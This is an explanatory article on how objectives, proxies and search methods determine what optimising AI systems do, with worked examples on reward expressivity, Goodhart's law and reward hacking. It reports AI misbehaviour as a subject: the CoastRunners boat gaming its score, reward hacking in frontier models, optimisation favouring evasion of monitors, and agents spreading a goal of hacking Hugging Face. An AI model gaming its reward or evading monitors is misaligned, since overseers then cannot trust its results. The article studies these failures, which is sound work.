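# How the choice of goal and search method determines what an optimising AI system does

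## What goals, search and outcomes are

An optimising system is a machine or program that scores options and acts on one that scores well. Route planners do this with roads, and chess engines do it with moves. A company training a chatbot does it with a long series of slightly different versions of the chatbot. The designers of such a system determine much of what it will do by picking a goal, which fixes what counts as better, and a search method, which fixes which options get scored. A goal can omit something people care about, and a search can miss the option that everyone would have preferred. Sometimes one error hides the other, so a system with a bad goal can behave well for years.

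### Outcomes, policies and environments

An *outcome* is the state of the world, or the whole course of events, that follows from what a system does. A *policy* is a rule that says what the system does in each situation. The *environment* is everything outside the system that responds to its actions.

A thermostat has all three, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, uses one as its first example. The situation is the room's temperature, and the only actions are heater on and heater off. One possible policy turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The room then warms or cools at a rate that depends on physics and that no policy can alter. Lambert's formula for the probability of a whole course of events, τ, keeps the two contributions apart. Written out one step after another, it is

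$$\Pr(\tau) = \mu(s_0)\cdot \pi(a_0 \mid s_0)\,E(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0)\cdot \pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\,E(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\cdots$$

Here μ is the probability of each starting state, π is the policy's probability of taking action *a* in state *s*, and E is the environment's probability of moving to the next state. The designer controls only π. The same policy produces a different outcome in a draughty house.

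Real systems also work from partial information. In Kevin Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy acts on an internal state that the system builds from its observations, which may not reveal everything about the environment. For example, a thermostat whose only sensor is in the hall cannot respond to a cold bedroom.

### Objectives, proxies and search methods

The *objective*, or "goal" in everyday language, is the function or ranking used to score the options during optimisation. The *true objective* is what the designers or the affected people want, and often nobody has written it down. Designers therefore use a *proxy*, a measurable objective used in its place. For example, a hospital that wants healthy patients might score its wards on waiting times. Proxies tend to stop matching the true objective when they are optimised hard, which is known as Goodhart's law.

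A *search method* is the procedure that generates options and keeps the better-scoring ones. Its *reachable set* contains the options it could return within given limits on time, computing power or trials. This set is usually smaller than the set of options the rules permit. For example, a program that improves a railway timetable by moving one train at a time may never reach a permitted timetable that requires moving forty trains at once.

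Goal and search are separate parts, and engineers do swap one while holding the other fixed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) defines an optimiser by two components, a search space and an algorithm for exploring it, and lists the function that does the scoring separately. (The options in that survey are whole configurations of an AI system: its instructions, its tools, sometimes its numerical parameters.)

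Reinforcement learning is a search over policies by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The thermostat in Lambert's example receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. It starts by switching the heater on and off at random, and over many episodes it learns a sensible rule.

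The reward for a thermostat is easy to write down, but nobody can write down the reward for a helpful answer. Developers instead collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements. The reward model takes an answer and returns a single score. This score is inherently a proxy, and Lambert holds that even a nearly perfectly trained reward model correlates at best with how well the chatbot serves its users.

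*Best-of-n* is a much simpler search. It draws n outputs from a model, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the model. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which put extra computing power into each question, often use related techniques.

*KL divergence* measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new distribution P and a starting distribution Q it is

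$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is zero when the two agree and grows when P puts weight on things that Q made unlikely. Developers commonly subtract a multiple β of this quantity from the reward during training. A large β keeps the model close to its starting behaviour, and a small β lets it chase the score. *Optimisation pressure* is the general term for how strongly a search favours high scores over starting behaviour.

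### Four limits on what can happen

If a thermostat with a learned policy is running and the room is still cold, there are four possible faults, and fixing the wrong one won't warm the room. The heater may be too weak for the house, so that no available action could warm the room, whatever the goal. Someone may have set the target to 50°F, so that the objective ranks a cold room above a warm one. Training may have stopped before it found a policy that works. Or the policy may be excellent, but a window is open.

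In symbols, let A be the set of policies that the system's actions allow, R the part of A that the search can reach, and U the objective. A search that finds the best member of its reachable set returns

$$\hat{\pi} \in \arg\max_{\pi \in R} U(\pi), \qquad R \subseteq A$$

and the environment then turns that policy into an outcome, possibly with some luck involved. U ranks only the members of R. An option outside R might have the highest score imaginable and it would make no difference.

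### A van with four routes

A delivery firm has four routes to the same depot, and the faster ones run through residential streets. One goal is to minimise driving time. Another is to minimise driving time plus a tenth of a minute for each household the van disturbs, so sparing ten households is worth one minute of driving. This example assumes that the firm and the residents would agree on the second goal, which makes driving time alone a flawed proxy for it.

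| Route | Minutes | Households disturbed | Score: time alone | Score: time plus 0.1 per household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40.0 |
| B | 34 | 5 | 34 | 34.5 |
| C | 31 | 60 | 31 | 37.0 |
| D | 28 | 200 | 28 | 48.0 |

We can give each goal to three planners. One has all four routes on its map, one has only A and B, and one has only C and D.

| Routes searched | Choice by time alone | Choice by time plus households |
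|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | D: 28 minutes, 200 households | B: 34 minutes, 5 households |
| A, B | B: 34 minutes, 5 households | B: 34 minutes, 5 households |
| C, D | D: 28 minutes, 200 households | C: 31 minutes, 60 households |

With only A and B on the map, the flawed goal does no harm, because the planner returns the same route as it would with the better goal. Anyone who audited the planner by watching the van would find nothing wrong. When the firm buys a better map, the van starts disturbing 200 households a trip, even though the goal has not changed.

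The planner that has only C and D fails in the opposite way. Its goal is right, but it still sends the van past 60 households because route B is not among the routes it compares. The better goal still helps here, since C beats D by 11 points on the score that matters. If the map contained only D, both goals would lead to the same poor result.

So a wider search can help or hurt, depending on the goal. Expanding the search from routes A and B to all four changes nothing under the better goal but loses 13.5 points under the flawed one. Expanding it from C and D to all four gains 2.5 points under the better goal and changes nothing under the flawed one. The other two limits also apply to the van. A cycle path might beat every route in the table, but a van cannot use it. Roadworks on route B could lengthen the trip from 34 minutes to 60 even after the planner has done everything right.

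Best-of-n sampling shows that pressure can change while reach stays the same. Suppose the planner draws n routes at random from all four, with repeats allowed, and keeps the fastest. With one draw, each route has a 25% chance and the van disturbs 66 households on average. With two draws, the planner picks route D 44% of the time and the average rises to 107. With ten, it picks D 94% of the time and the average is 192. The planner can reach the same four routes in each case, but more draws make it select more strongly for speed. The KL divergence from the starting distribution measures this pressure. It is 0.17 after two draws and 1.16 after ten, with a maximum of 1.39 for a planner that always picks D.

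*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this kind of pressure. Its optimiser takes a starting distribution over states of the world, a target function that scores each state, and a number k for optimising power, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0 the distribution stays the same. As k grows, the expected score never falls, and in the limit all the probability gathers where the score is close to its maximum. The paper's main example multiplies each state's starting probability by e raised to the power of k times its score, then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Lambert derives the same formula as the best possible policy under a KL penalty, with 1/β in place of k, so k corresponds to a setting that developers choose.

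The definition leaves out limits on which states a system can reach. It gives every state some probability at the start and lets optimising power grow without bound, so every state is within reach, as with the planner that has the full map. In the paper's railway example, a controller sets two switches, which gives four possible states, and its scores match human values in three of them. The fourth is a collision, which people score at 0 and the controller scores at 1.0, above the 0.9 that both give to letting the trains run straight on. With enough optimising power, the controller makes the trains collide. If it had no way to set both switches to "turn", it would let them run straight on, even with the same defective scores.

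### What counts as an optimiser

The van planner obviously qualifies. Other cases are harder, and the two best-known tests look in different places.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal workings. A system is an optimiser if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. The paper's counterexample to looser definitions is a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, and there would be less water in the bottle without it, but it runs no algorithm. The optimiser is the person who searched through possible shapes for one that would hold water. The paper therefore separates what a system *is optimised to do* from what it *optimises for*. Most image classifiers are optimised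 to do a task but don't optimise for anything themselves. A trained network that does run its own search may have a goal that differs from its training objective.

Behaviour alone is not enough to identify a system's goal, because the same behaviour fits too many goals. Any object, even a brick, perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever the object does and 0 to everything else. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Its random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, since no behaviour would do any better at getting cheese. Behavioural definitions need some further condition to exclude such cases.

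*The ground of optimization*, by Alex Flint, gives a test for whether a physical system is optimising. The test applies to the whole system, without separating the thing that optimises from the thing it works on. The system must tend to move towards a small set of target configurations from a much larger set of starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. A program that computes the square root of two by repeated small corrections passes, because it still arrives at 1.41421 if someone overwrites its current estimate halfway through. Billiard balls in motion fail, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle also fails, because the water only stays where it already was, and a drop placed outside the bottle does not go back in.

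The tests give different results for a tree. If someone cuts off a branch, moves the soil around or even saws through the trunk, the tree grows back towards its full size. Flint therefore counts it as an optimising system, and a more robust one than anything people had built when he wrote. Hubinger and colleagues do not count plants as optimisers, because evolution did the searching and the plant only carries out the heuristics that resulted.

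A system can also search without seeming to meet Flint's definition. Commenting on Flint's essay, John Wentworth gave the example of best-of-n, which tries many options in parallel and picks the best. It plainly searches, but it makes no gradual approach to a target that a disturbance could interrupt. He raised the same objection with a program that uses algebra to find the lowest point of a curve in one go. Another reader replied that the algebra program does pass Flint's test, because the memory cell for its answer can start with any content and always ends with the right one. Wentworth answered that every deterministic program with an output would then pass, and the reader more or less accepted this. Defending the definition this way therefore makes it much less selective.

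The internal test is the more useful of the two for asking how goals and searches shape outcomes, because it requires a system to contain both. Flint's measure, retargetability, assesses the same thing from outside. It is whether a tiny change to a system would give it a new target and leave it just as good at reaching it. A robot that moves a vase is highly retargetable, because changing a few memory cells would make it move the vase somewhere else. The van planner needs only one edited line. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley has nothing similar to edit, and a tree would need new DNA in all its cells at once. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, notes that most definitions count cases like the ball as optimisation, while most people are interested in optimisation that is unusual or impressive.

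The internal test is hard to apply to large neural networks because researchers can only partly interpret how they work. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that no one has yet found a definition of "goal" precise enough to measure one in an AI system. The paper rejects the old reply that goals belong only to the human operator. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after getting it from another AI agent.

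## Which behaviours a goal can pick out

An objective affects a search only through how it ranks the options. If the van planner counted seconds instead of minutes, every score under the time-only goal would be sixty times larger, but the planner would still return the same route. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare reward numbers to words. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions have the same meaning if they put behaviours in the same order. Some goals that look very different are therefore the same. Reward functions of the usual kind also cannot produce every ordering.

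The usual kind of goal is a *Markov reward*, a number that depends only on the current state and action and not on how the system got there. A policy's score is the expected sum of these rewards. Later rewards normally count for less because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ below 1.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank, and neither does adding the same constant to every policy's total. Adding a constant to every *step* can change the ranking, because a robot that earns an extra point for each step in a maze may score best by never leaving. But if training includes a KL penalty with a fixed weight β, multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so the trained system moves further from its starting behaviour.

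Designers often add small rewards along the way, because a distant goal gives a learner little to go on. This is called reward shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it is safe. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number (its "potential"), and for each move from state *s* to state *s′* add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

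Over a long run the intermediate terms cancel and only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This shifts every policy's total by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Abel and Ho illustrate this with a runner who wants to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and sets herself the intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. If she is rewarded for improving but not penalised for slipping back, her best plan is to alternate slow and fast days forever. Alternating between 4:30 and 4:20 earns her ten minutes' worth of reward every second day, but she never gets near four hours. A matching penalty for slipping back cancels the gain. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change which policy is best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*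 (2022) extends this work to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies.

### Two trips and two streets

A reward of 1 whenever the system does what a particular policy would do, and 0 otherwise, makes that policy the best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that this works for any policy that picks a definite action from the current state alone. But they consider making a policy the best too weak a test, because in a complex environment the search usually won't find the best policy. What the system does then depends on how the reward ranks the other policies, as it did for the planner that had only routes C and D.

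Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) set a stricter requirement in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A designer names a set of acceptable policies, and the reward must score each of them above every policy outside the set. They prove that for some sets no Markov reward can do this. Their smallest example has two states and two actions, and the van can illustrate it.

Suppose the van makes one trip out and one trip back each day, and can use High Street or Canal Street for each. Residents will accept at most one trip a day on each street. A Markov reward for this problem consists of four numbers: *a*<sub>H</sub> and *a*<sub>C</sub> for the two streets on the way out, and *b*<sub>H</sub> and *b*<sub>C</sub> for the way back.

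| Out | Back | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Canal | yes | *a*<sub>H</sub> + *b*<sub>C</sub> |
| Canal | High | yes | *a*<sub>C</sub> + *b*<sub>H</sub> |
| High | High | no | *a*<sub>H</sub> + *b*<sub>H</sub> |
| Canal | Canal | no | *a*<sub>C</sub> + *b*<sub>C</sub> |

The two acceptable totals add up to *a*<sub>H</sub> + *a*<sub>C</sub> + *b*<sub>H</sub> + *b*<sub>C</sub>, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four numbers can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the designer makes the acceptable policies tie for best, the unacceptable ones tie with them. Discounting doesn't help, since it only shrinks the *b* terms.

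A small change to the residents' demand makes it expressible. If they object only to taking Canal Street both ways, a reward of 1 for High Street and 0 for Canal Street puts that policy last with a total of 0, while the other three score 1 or 2. The designer has to accept that the three good policies don't score equally, because Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward can make those three tie for best without the fourth tying too.

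Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, there were some sets that no reward could express. Rewards could express fewer of the sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that either builds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but the algorithm needs a full description of the environment.

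Adding memory fixes the van problem. If the state on the way back includes the street used on the way out, a reward of 1 for switching streets is enough. A *reward machine*, a small automaton that tracks the relevant part of the past, adds this memory systematically. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), it lets designers use standard learning algorithms on rewards that depend on history. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that reward machines can express the two-street ordering. Linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "eventually reach the depot", can express it too. In a predictable environment, though, a temporal-logic goal can only sort deterministic policies into two classes, so it can't rank three routes from best to worst.

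### Caution and competing aims

Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over a 50% chance of 11, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this caution by applying a curve that flattens out, such as a square root, to the total. The guaranteed option then scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that a designer can't in general build this curve into a Markov reward. They show that if two Markov rewards rank every possible course of events the same way, their totals can differ only by a positive multiple and a constant (the proof assumes a discount factor of at least 0.5). A flattening curve makes an extra point worth less to a system that already has many, but a Markov reward can't depend on the running total.

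They find a similar limit for goals with several parts. A single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if it amounts to a weighted sum of the parts. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out giving one aim strict priority over another, maximising the result for whichever aim is doing worst, and maximising one aim subject to a minimum on another. For example, a van meant to serve whichever of two districts has had less service needs a record of which one it has visited less.

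The reinforcement learning researchers Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton took the opposite view in 2021. They argued that a single reward number can represent weighted combinations of aims and also risk-averse preferences (quoted in *Scalar reward is not enough*, 2021). They are right about weighted combinations, but they are right about risk aversion only if the state includes the running total or the designer knows the environment well enough to build the caution in by hand. Skalse and Abate note that special-purpose learning algorithms already exist for many goals that a Markov reward can't express, so a system may still be able to learn such a goal.

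Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state exactly when a Markov reward is enough. They start from preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. A Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if five conditions hold. (They let the discount factor vary from step to step.)

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
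|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A verdict on every pair, even if it is a tie | Justice and mercy, if nobody can compare them |
| Transitivity | No cycles | Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in equal proportions, never reverses the preference | A cap on average disturbance |
| Continuity | For any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one | Safety that no gain may buy, however small the risk |
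| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | One trip a day on each street |

A goal with an ordinary cap violates the independence condition. Suppose the delivery firm wants the fastest service that disturbs at most 50 households per trip on average. It prefers route B (34 minutes, 5 households) to route D (28 minutes, 200 households), because D exceeds the cap. Now suppose the firm uses either B or D one day in five and route A (40 minutes, no households) on the other days. The mixture with D averages 37.6 minutes and 40 households, and the mixture with B averages 38.8 minutes and 1 household. Both meet the cap, so the firm now prefers the mixture with D because it is faster.

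### Utilities over whole histories

A defender of reward maximisation can reply that any coherent preference fits a single utility, as long as the utility applies to whole histories. Bowling and colleagues agree that this follows from the first four conditions alone. After each step, pay the system the change in utility that the step made:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

where *h* is the history so far and *t* is the new step. The payments add up to the utility of the whole history. Risk aversion over totals and the two-street rule both become expressible.

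Computing this reward can require remembering everything that has happened, which Bowling and colleagues note may be beyond any bounded system or observer. Learning from it is harder still. A van with four routes has about a million possible histories after ten trips and about a trillion after twenty, so the same history almost never recurs. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are a reasonable target for learning. If such rewards count as goals, even a brick has a goal. The reply also covers only preferences that meet the first four conditions, so it doesn't apply to the cap on average disturbance, or to values that people refuse to compare, which *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts among the things a reward function must leave out.

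Reward machines are a sensible compromise when someone knows which part of the past matters. Reward models for chatbots avoid some of the problem because they score a complete answer at once. But the problem returns with rules that apply across many conversations, such as not sending every user to the same restaurant.

### Scoring outcomes and scoring actions

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes goals that score outcomes, which it calls consequentialist, from goals that score actions directly, which it calls deontological. The goal of imitating human drivers scores actions, so a turn is good if a human would have made it, wherever it leads. The goal of minimising driving time scores an outcome, so any turn is good if it gets the vehicle to its destination sooner.

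Outcome goals are attractive because the designer doesn't need to know how to achieve the outcome. Someone could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a fixed outcome-scoring goal leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe. A goal that scores actions avoids rewarding strange methods for their results, but it requires someone who can recognise a good action.

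A designer can easily turn a goal about how the system acts into a goal about outcomes by accident. Suppose the designer subtracts one point for each lie and trains the system to maximise its total. Telling one lie now to prevent two later raises the total, so the goal has become to minimise the number of lies over time. To avoid this, the designer has to score each action separately and give it no credit for its later effects.

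### Penalties and constraints

With a weighted penalty of a tenth of a minute per household, the van may disturb any number of households if it saves enough time. Suppose roadworks add 24 minutes to routes A and B. Their penalised scores rise to 64 and 58.5, so the planner switches to route C, which scores 37 and disturbs 60 households. A cap of 50 households on every trip would keep the van on route B, which takes 58 minutes. Similarly, a system with a weighted penalty for side effects can still cause large ones if they improve its result on the main goal enough.

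Raising the penalty per household is a poor substitute for a cap. At ten minutes per household, the planner with the original driving times picks route A over B, which adds six minutes to the trip to spare five households that the cap would have allowed it to disturb. A fixed penalty of 1,000 minutes for any trip that disturbs more than 50 households works better. It has the same effect as the cap until a forbidden route saves more than 1,000 minutes, whereas a true cap rules out that route however much time it saves.

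Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose building AI assistants around this difference. The assistant first works out which constraints apply in the context *c*. It then removes every candidate action that fails one of them, and only then picks the best of the rest by softer standards such as helpfulness and style:

$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}}(c) = \{a \in \mathcal{A}(c) : a \text{ meets every active constraint}\}, \qquad a^* \in \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{ok}}(c)} U_{\text{soft}}(a, c)$$

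If nothing passes the filter, or the assistant can't tell what passes, it should ask for clarification, refuse, admit its uncertainty, request confirmation or hand the matter to a human. Zhou and colleagues treat these responses as actions too. Taken literally, this means the filter rarely rules out everything, because a refusal usually passes even when no ordinary answer does.

The first step matters because weights can't replace it. Suppose a user asks for summaries of two documents, one that they own and one that contains someone else's private data. If the candidate answers get the same scores for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy in both cases, any fixed set of weights will rank them the same way, even though only the second request calls for a privacy constraint. Zhou and colleagues accept that a single score could work if it included the missing facts about context, but it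 is hard to know which facts those are.

Their paper offers a framework rather than a finished algorithm, and they expect two kinds of failure. Overly broad constraints will make an assistant refuse harmless requests. If the first step mistakes a high-risk request for a casual one, the constraints don't apply, and the assistant picks the most helpful answer from a list that still includes the forbidden ones.

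## What happens to the things a goal leaves out

Constraints and penalties protect only what a designer thought to name. Designers tend to name the few things they can measure, so the system can change anything else without lowering its score.

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later generalised this into the familiar wording of Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* quotes a more specific version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If an objective depends on only some of the variables that a system can affect, the system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and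 people may care a great deal about one of those variables.

If a large change in a variable the goal leaves out would raise the score even slightly, the highest-scoring option is one that makes a large change. The van planner chose such an option when it picked route D over route C, disturbing 140 more households to save three minutes.

### The boat race of 2016

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a reinforcement learning agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human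 players.

A better search would not have sent the boat to the finish, because hitting targets in the lagoon scored more points than completing the course in the normal way. DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. Potential-based shaping would not have changed it.

This kind of failure, in which a system scores well on the proxy without doing what the designers intended, is called *reward hacking*. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that the documents published with recent frontier models still report it. It may be getting rarer, though. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

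### Objectives as lossy compression

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an objective as a lossy compression of what people want. People care about many features of an answer, such as truth, tone and safety, but the score reduces them to one number, so very different behaviours can get the same score. If a flawed checker gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument equal marks, training favours whichever is easier to produce. Penalties can be incomplete in the same way. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) argues that penalising only the violations a monitor detects can favour evading the monitor over obeying the rule.

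*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single score can rank every option the way a task requires. The van's better goal, minutes plus a tenth of a minute per household, reduces each route to one number but loses nothing that the firm or the residents care about. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising under such compression. It happens only when the score omits or misvalues information and the search can exploit that.

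### A school with ten hours

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a model of when an omission does damage. The world has several attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one means less of another. The designer gives the system a proxy that names only some of the attributes, and the system keeps raising it. In symbols, the system solves

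$$\max_{s}\ \tilde U(s_{\text{named}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ s_i \ge b_i \text{ for every } i$$

where *s* lists the attributes, C is a cost that rises with every attribute, and *b*<sub>i</sub> is the lowest value that attribute *i* can take. People's own utility, U(s), depends on all the attributes.

Suppose a school divides ten hours a week between a tested subject, which gets *x* hours, and an untested one, which gets *y*. True utility is ln *x* + ln *y*, so each extra hour of a subject adds less than the one before. The proxy is *x* alone.

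| Tested hours (the proxy) | Untested hours | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The proxy works well at first. The pupils really did have too little of the tested subject, and the first three hours that the school moves make them better off. By eight hours the whole gain has gone. After that the loss has no limit, although the proxy can never rise above 10. Anyone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement from the top of the table to the bottom. (Language models trained against reward models can show a similar rise and fall.)

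Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the optimisation process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not yet have settled.

### When the loss has no limit

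An attribute's minimum may be tolerable, but the paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which continued optimisation takes true utility below any given level *u*.

The argument makes two assumptions. The first is that, for any utility level *u*, the feasible states with utility of at least *u* form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than *u*. The second is that an attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough to allow the following trade. Among the feasible states with utility of at least *u*, one has the highest proxy score. Reducing the omitted attribute a little further to increase one the proxy includes produces a feasible state with a higher score, so the new state's utility must be below *u*. A system that keeps raising the proxy must therefore eventually move to states with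 utility below *u*, whichever search algorithm it uses.

Diminishing returns are enough to meet the first condition, with some technical assumptions. The paper defines an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, and requires this to shrink towards zero as the attribute grows. In the school the sensitivities are 1/*x* and 1/*y*. (The school's loss becomes unlimited as *y* nears zero because of the logarithm. In the paper's version, the attribute itself must be able to fall a very long way.)

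The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the designers included in the goal, true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

Neth doubts that these are the right conditions. The theorem depends heavily on low minimums, and real minimums may be higher. If a rule guarantees the untested subject three hours, maximising *x* stops at seven hours, where utility is 3.04, above the starting 2.77. If the rule guarantees only one hour, utility ends at 2.20. The first condition also excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value, yet a proxy can plainly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

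Neth's replacement, *Actual Balance*, is easier to check because it requires only a ranking of states, not numerical utilities. It holds when some unnamed attribute is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. The school with a one-hour guarantee meets this condition, but the one with a three-hour guarantee doesn't. The conclusion is weaker, since the loss need not be unlimited. Neither version establishes how soon the loss arrives.

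### Two remedies

One remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper is to stop the system from changing the unnamed attributes. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy values the named attributes as people do. In the school example, all ten hours are in use at (2, 8), so a system that must leave *y* alone can't raise *x*. If the school had started at (2, 6) with two hours idle, the system could have raised *x* to 4 and utility from 2.48 to 3.18. The remedy therefore lets a system use idle resources but not correct a bad division of resources already in use. It is also hard to build, because nobody can list everything the system should leave alone. Impact measures, which penalise change more generally, are an attempt to avoid the need for such a list.

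The other remedy is to keep updating the proxy. At regular intervals, people look at the current state and name the attributes with the highest sensitivity. At (2, 8), an extra hour of the tested subject (*x*) is worth about 0.5, compared with about 0.125 for the untested subject (*y*), so they name *x*. At (5, 5), both are worth 0.2, and they stop. If the system overshoots to (6, 4), they name *y*.

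This works if the system changes the world slowly compared with people's reactions, lets them change its goal and doesn't waste resources. If it can waste resources, it might destroy a large amount of *y* to gain a little *x*, and the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately. Combining the remedies gives the best result. If people always name the most and least sensitive attributes and the system holds the rest constant, the process converges on the best state.

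Neth objects that someone who can measure every attribute and its sensitivity hardly needs a proxy. A less demanding approach is to stop the system whenever things seem to be getting worse overall. This won't reach the best state, and people still have to notice the decline. They may notice late if the harm is delayed, or blame the wrong cause.

### Proxies that can never mislead

A designer might hope for a proxy that needs no supervision at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would take. Write J for a policy's expected total reward. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

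$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

and *unhackable* if no such pair exists. Raising an unhackable proxy can never lower the true reward, though it may leave it unchanged.

Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
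| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the attic alone outscores the bedroom and kitchen together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the attic and bedroom together outscore the kitchen |

Leaving out the kitchen does no harm in the first row, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms the proxy includes. But leaving out two rooms is harmful, because together they are worth more than the one the proxy still includes.

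Even in the first row, the proxy is unhackable only if the robot can't act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, with a one-in-ten chance each day, averages 0.1 a day on both the proxy and the true reward. One that cleans only the kitchen, every day, gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The proxy is therefore hackable, because it ranks the first policy higher even though its true reward is lower.

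Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the robot can use any random mixture of actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards ranks all policies equally. Mixing can shrink a policy's advantage on the proxy to almost nothing while the true loss stays large. The result still holds when only policies that already score well on the proxy are considered.

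The restrictions on unhackable proxies are weaker when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of the relevant theorem, which states that, apart from a degenerate case, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. A designer can't tell from the theorem whether a particular proxy is one of these.

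The definition is strict by design, since a single bad pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no search would ever move from one to the other. Nearly all proxies are hackable by this definition, but a search doesn't always exploit them. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and others in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

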